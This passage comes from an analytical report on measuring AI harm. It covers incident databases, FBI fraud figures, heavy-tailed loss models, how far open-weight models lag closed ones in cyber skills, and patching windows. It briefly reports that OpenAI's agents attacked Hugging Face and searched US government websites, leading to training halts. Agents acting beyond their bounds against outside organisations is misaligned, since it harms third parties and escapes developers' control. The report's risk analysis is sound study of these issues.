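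Researchers can't correct the biological models in this way, because even five years without an epidemic would be only weak evidence for the baseline risk over the higher one. Laboratory trials can improve the estimate of p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, but the estimate of how many people would try is weaker. Nobody can measure that number by experiment, and the few historical cases come from a time when hardly anyone had the necessary skills. If the true number of would-be attackers is ten times the assumed one, the expected deaths are about ten times as high, however precisely a trial has measured how much AI helps them.

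## Recorded harm, the spread of capabilities and the response of defenders

Records of real losses are a weak check on modelled losses because they capture only a small share of the harm, and that share changes from year to year. They are least informative about very large losses, which may matter most by 2030.

### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database collects cases mainly from news reports, and the OECD runs a similar monitor. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that both contain only what somebody has published or volunteered. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database listed 1,200 incidents by October 2025. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) found 1,331 incidents involving children in these two collections and a third. A count for one group of victims can exceed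 another source's count for everyone, so the totals reflect the collections more than the amount of harm.

The number of recorded incidents is a product of three factors:

recorded incidents = use × harm per unit of use × share of harm recorded

If the count of recorded harms rises fourfold, AI may have become four times as dangerous per use, or people may have used it twice as much while reporters and victims recorded twice as large a share of the harm.

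The share of AI harm that gets recorded can change a lot without anyone noticing. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record and report it, and then the report has to reach the database and meet its definitions. If 70% of cases pass each filter, 12% end up in the database. If 80% pass each one, 26% do, so the count more than doubles with no change in harm. Dramatic cases with English-speaking victims pass most easily. Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, often produce no single event to report.

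Abraham and colleagues tested the database on self-driving cars, because California requires companies to report every collision. From 2019 to early 2025, the database recorded at most 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When the researchers sorted each series into phases such as "rapid expansion", the two matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The database did poorly in the one field where a good check exists, though news-based counts may work better for other kinds of AI.

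Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried to divide incidents by use. Their incident index averages media reports, lawsuits and safety disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. It rose 3.8-fold from 2023 to 2025, while an index of use rose 19-fold, so recorded incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. (Trout works for a company that insures AI.)

The size of the fall depends heavily on the comparison. Media-reported incidents fell by 91% relative to what businesses spent on access to AI models. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports fell by only 12.5% relative to ChatGPT messages, though over one year instead of two. The moderation figures include harm that OpenAI prevented, and Trout and colleagues suspect that news coverage misses a growing share of incidents. A fall in the rate is plausible, but three yearly data points can't establish a trend. Harm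 can also increase while the rate falls, and the incident index nearly quadrupled because use grew so quickly.

### Losses from fraud and cybercrime

Victims reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The FBI also reported AI-linked cases separately for the first time. They accounted for more than 22,000 complaints (about 2% of the total) and nearly $893 million in losses (about 4%).

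The average AI-linked complaint involved about $40,000, twice the average for all complaints, but this doesn't show that AI makes frauds bigger. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI-linked losses came from investment scams. Victims of those scams lost nearly $120,000 each on average, whether or not AI was involved, so a high share of them would by itself raise the average for AI-linked complaints.

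Without an AI figure for 2024, nobody can calculate how fast these losses are growing. Even if all $893 million in AI-related losses had been new in 2025, they would account for only about a fifth of the $4.3 billion increase in total reported losses. The FBI thinks the AI figure may be too low, which is plausible because the victim of a fake phone call may never learn that software produced the voice. But a fraudster who used AI to write a message might have stolen the same money without it.

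More reporting could also explain much of the overall growth in reported losses. Complaints rose from 859,532 to 1,008,597, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, so reported losses per complaint rose by only about 7%. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) estimates true losses at about seven times the reported figure. If true losses had stayed at $150 billion, a rise in the reported share from 11% to 14% would have produced the whole 26% increase.

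Ransomware shows how much the official figures can miss. Victims reported just over $32 million in ransomware losses to the FBI in 2025, whereas Chainalysis counted $813 million in ransom payments worldwide for 2024. The FBI figure is about 4% of the Chainalysis figure, but the United States probably accounts for far more than 4% of worldwide payments.

If victims report AI-linked fraud as rarely as other online fraud, true AI-linked losses in the United States were about $6.4 billion in 2025. Those losses would have to grow by about 40% a year for the total from 2026 to 2030 to reach the Delphi panel's $100 billion threshold. That growth would be fast but plausible, and the total could reach the threshold without any single disaster.

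### When AI agents reached real organisations

Fraud figures would not include the incidents behind OpenAI's training halts of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face and the searches of US government websites, because nobody was using the agents to commit a crime.

The known harm is mostly lost time and disruption: the two halts, a security overhaul and warnings to more than 100 organisations. A database might record this as two incidents or more than a hundred, depending on whether it counts causes or affected organisations.

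A few cases show that such attacks can happen, but they give very little information about how often they will. If two independent incidents happen in a year, the 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about one every four years to seven a year. This range assumes that conditions stay the same, but OpenAI has since changed its safeguards and its models have continued to improve.

Outsiders also can't calculate an incident rate, because they don't know how many times the agents ran. Two incidents in 10,000 runs would be alarming, while two in 10 million would suggest that most runs stay within bounds. Incidents could become more common even as agents become safer. If developers run them ten times as often and each run is half as likely to go wrong, the expected number of incidents rises fivefold.

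Both cases come from one company, so they are a poor sample of the industry. Other developers may have better safeguards, or they may have worse monitoring and notice fewer incidents.

### Why past averages can be far too low

Counting incidents would be a reasonable way to track damage if they were all about the same size. But losses from some hazards have a heavy tail, meaning that a few events account for much of the total. A common model is the power law, applied above to deaths in disasters:

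P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α

Here m is the smallest loss in the record, and a lower α means a heavier tail. Among n events, the typical largest loss is the size that one event in n exceeds, which is m × n^(1/α). Doubling the number of events multiplies this loss by 2^(1/α), which is about 1.4 when α is 2 and about 2.4 when α is 0.8.

The table assumes a minimum loss of $10,000. In the last row, the number of events doubles every year for five years, which is close to the recent growth rate of Trout and colleagues' incident index.

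| Number of events | Typical largest loss if α = 2 | Typical largest loss if α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $320,000 | $56 million |
| 2,000 | $450,000 | $130 million |
| 32,000 | $1.8 million | $4.3 billion |

The number of events grows 32-fold in both columns. The typical largest loss grows less than sixfold with the lighter tail, but 76-fold with the heavier one, even though no type of event has become more dangerous.

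A short record also gives a misleading average. With α at 0.8, a record of 1,000 events whose largest loss was $56 million would average about $240,000 per event. But if losses can reach $100 billion, the long-run average is about $960,000. An insurer who charged the historical average would collect only a quarter of what it eventually paid out, because the other three quarters would come from events too rare to have occurred in the first thousand. If losses had no upper limit, the average would never converge, because the mean is infinite for any α of 1 or less.

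These exponents are illustrations, and a few years of patchy data on AI losses are not enough to estimate the real one. There is some reason to expect a heavy tail. Trout and colleagues cite figures showing that three providers supply more than 80% of business deployments of large AI models, so one defect could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. The worst recorded cases have also become more serious, from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025, though the claims in those lawsuits are only allegations.

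Indirect damage could make the tail even heavier. In Trout and colleagues' worst case, a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage costs several trillion dollars in lost output, partly because insurers suddenly withdraw cover. Insurers similarly withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of September 2001, when construction projects stalled and aircraft stayed on the ground.

### How quickly open models catch up

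Future losses also depend on who can get hold of a capability. Developers lose control of open-weight models once they release them, so researchers measure how long these models take to match closed ones.

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, behind the best closed models since January, up from its previous estimate of three months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers AISI's July tests of cyber skills alone, found a lag of four to seven months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, estimated in April that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. It later tested another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

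| Evaluator | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available since January 2026 | Many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Many benchmarks | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Many benchmarks | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber skills | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Separate cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |

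The choice of test explains part of the spread. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Claude Mythos Preview 99.5% on one set of mathematics problems, but they scored 42% and 80% on an unpublished CAISI test that involves rewriting programs in another language. Scores near the maximum hide the gap between models, and developers can't train on a test they haven't seen. AISI likewise found a longer lag on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long series of steps, but it had fewer of these tests and is less confident in the result.

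The evaluators also report different trends. AISI's estimate of the lag on cyber tasks fell from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025, while Epoch's estimate of the general lag grew slightly. Both could be right, since open models may be catching up faster in cyber skills than in other fields. But these estimates compare open models with closed models that are already several months old, so they don't show how long open models will take to match the latest jump in capabilities.

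In April 2026, AISI observed a jump in cyber skills with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open models trail these two by four to seven months, they would match their cyber skills between August and November 2026. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in mid-July, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest closed models. That result rules out a lag of less than about three months for this model, but it is consistent with the usual four to seven months.

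### Cheaper attacks and wider use

Attackers also benefit from falling prices. AISI estimates that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model completed less of the attack, so shorter tasks that it and Opus 4.5 always solved give a fairer comparison. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task on those tasks and DeepSeek's model $0.28, a 45-fold difference.

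The price gap is smaller for general use. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares models, reported in April that three leading open-weight models cost between a sixth and half as much as closed models of comparable intelligence. Fraudsters who need fluent text rather than skilled hacking have had little reason to wait for the newest models.

Business spending on access to leading models grew 25-fold between 2023 and 2025, which suggests that businesses are adopting AI quickly too. Trout and colleagues also cite surveys in which about 60% of business leaders say they have deliberately slowed adoption because they worry about errors, and only one in five businesses reports mature rules for autonomous agents. Both the spending figures and the surveys can be right, because a company can buy far more AI while keeping it away from its most important systems. But more access to AI without better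 rules creates more opportunities for accidents.

### How long defenders have

The lag gives defenders time to find flaws with a closed model before attackers can use an equally capable open one. They lose part of that time getting access to the model, and in the rest they have to find the flaws, write the fixes and persuade everyone to install them.

Suppose finding a flaw and fixing it takes one month, and half of the remaining vulnerable computers install the fix every two months. With a lag of L months, the share still vulnerable when attackers catch up is

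(1/2)^((L − 1) / 2)

This leaves about 4% of computers exposed with a lag of 10 months, 13% with 7 months and 35% with 4 months. Shortening the lag from 10 to 4 months therefore leaves eight times as many computers exposed. If half of the remaining unpatched computers installed the fix every month instead, a 4-month lag would again leave only 13% exposed. In this example, faster patching can make up for three months of lost lead time, so controls on models are only one way to protect these computers.

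The lead is also small in capability terms. AISI estimated in February that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that defenders' best models can handle tasks about two to three times as long as attackers' open models can. That advantage is useful, but a small company still using last year's tools doesn't have it.

This calculation assumes that attackers can't use closed models, which is too optimistic. Criminals can sign up for accounts or steal them, and safeguards sometimes fail. Open models remove even these obstacles. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of CAISI's ten tasks that involved developing an attack on a known flaw. AISI says safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models.

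### Slow institutions and fast attackers

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, makes the best-known case against expecting sudden, widespread harm. It separates progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption. Organisations have to change how they work to use a new technology well, and they do this especially slowly where mistakes can kill. Rapid progress on benchmarks therefore doesn't mean that AI will soon run power grids or hospitals.

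Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the best defences against misuse usually lie outside the model. A request for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email filters, banks and trained staff have more context, and they protect against messages written by any model or by a person. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience, and it doesn't require governments to stop everyone from getting capable models.

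Some of the records support them. AI was linked to only 4% of the online crime losses reported to the FBI in 2025, although chatbots had been widely available for several years. Ordinary defences also recover money. Help Net Security reports that an FBI team that tries to stop fraudulent transfers froze $679 million in 2025, 58% of the amount at stake in the cases it took on. That is only about 3% of all reported losses, so the method works well when victims act in time, but most apparently don't.

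Evidence on defences against deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) is mixed. Abraham and colleagues adjusted reports of deepfake incidents for media attention and for the popularity of the software that makes them. In their data, incidents fell after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020. After March 2022 they rose to a higher level and stayed there for 43 months. Broad measures such as international declarations and the EU AI Act had no visible benefit. The software's popularity among programmers is a crude measure of use, and a fall after a policy doesn't prove that the policy caused it. Still, the pattern fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defences work best close to where the harm occurs.

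The same study contrasts this with self-driving cars. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company could suspend all its autonomous vehicles at once. No company could shut down deepfake software that thousands of people had already copied, and open-weight models have the same problem.

The main objection to the "normal technology" argument is that attackers don't have to wait for institutions to adopt AI. A hospital may take years to approve an AI system, but a criminal group can use one against that hospital the day it is released. Autonomous agents depend even less on adoption, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without Hugging Face having to adopt them first. Slow institutions may even be at greater risk, because organisations that are slow to adopt AI are often slow to install security updates too.

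Attackers also face bottlenecks, though. The FBI says that organised crime groups in Southeast Asia run many of the biggest investment scams, using trafficked people as forced labour. The groups also have to move and launder the money. AI might replace much of the labour, perhaps quickly, but the groups would still need safe bank accounts. The objection is strongest for attacks that take place entirely on computers and need little help from other people.

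Defenders used the new capabilities in 2026. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and Trout and colleagues cite Mozilla's account of using it to make Firefox more secure. This is the kind of adaptation Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But finding flaws faster helps only if somebody can repair them. A browser maker can send a fix to its users automatically, while a factory or a local government may run software that nobody maintains any more.

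By late October, the outside reviewers of OpenAI's internal systems had still not verified the company's fixes. If independent checks take months at a well-funded AI company, an ordinary company is unlikely to complete them within a four-month lag.

So far the evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor on harm that requires institutions to hand over control, and their critics on attacks against badly maintained computers. Loss figures will be slow to show how much damage those attacks do. The FBI published its 2025 figures in April 2026, the same month that AI models' cyber skills jumped. On the same schedule, it will publish 2026 losses in April 2027. At the usual lag, open models would have caught up five to eight months earlier, so a government that waited for the figures would have lost its chance to prepare.
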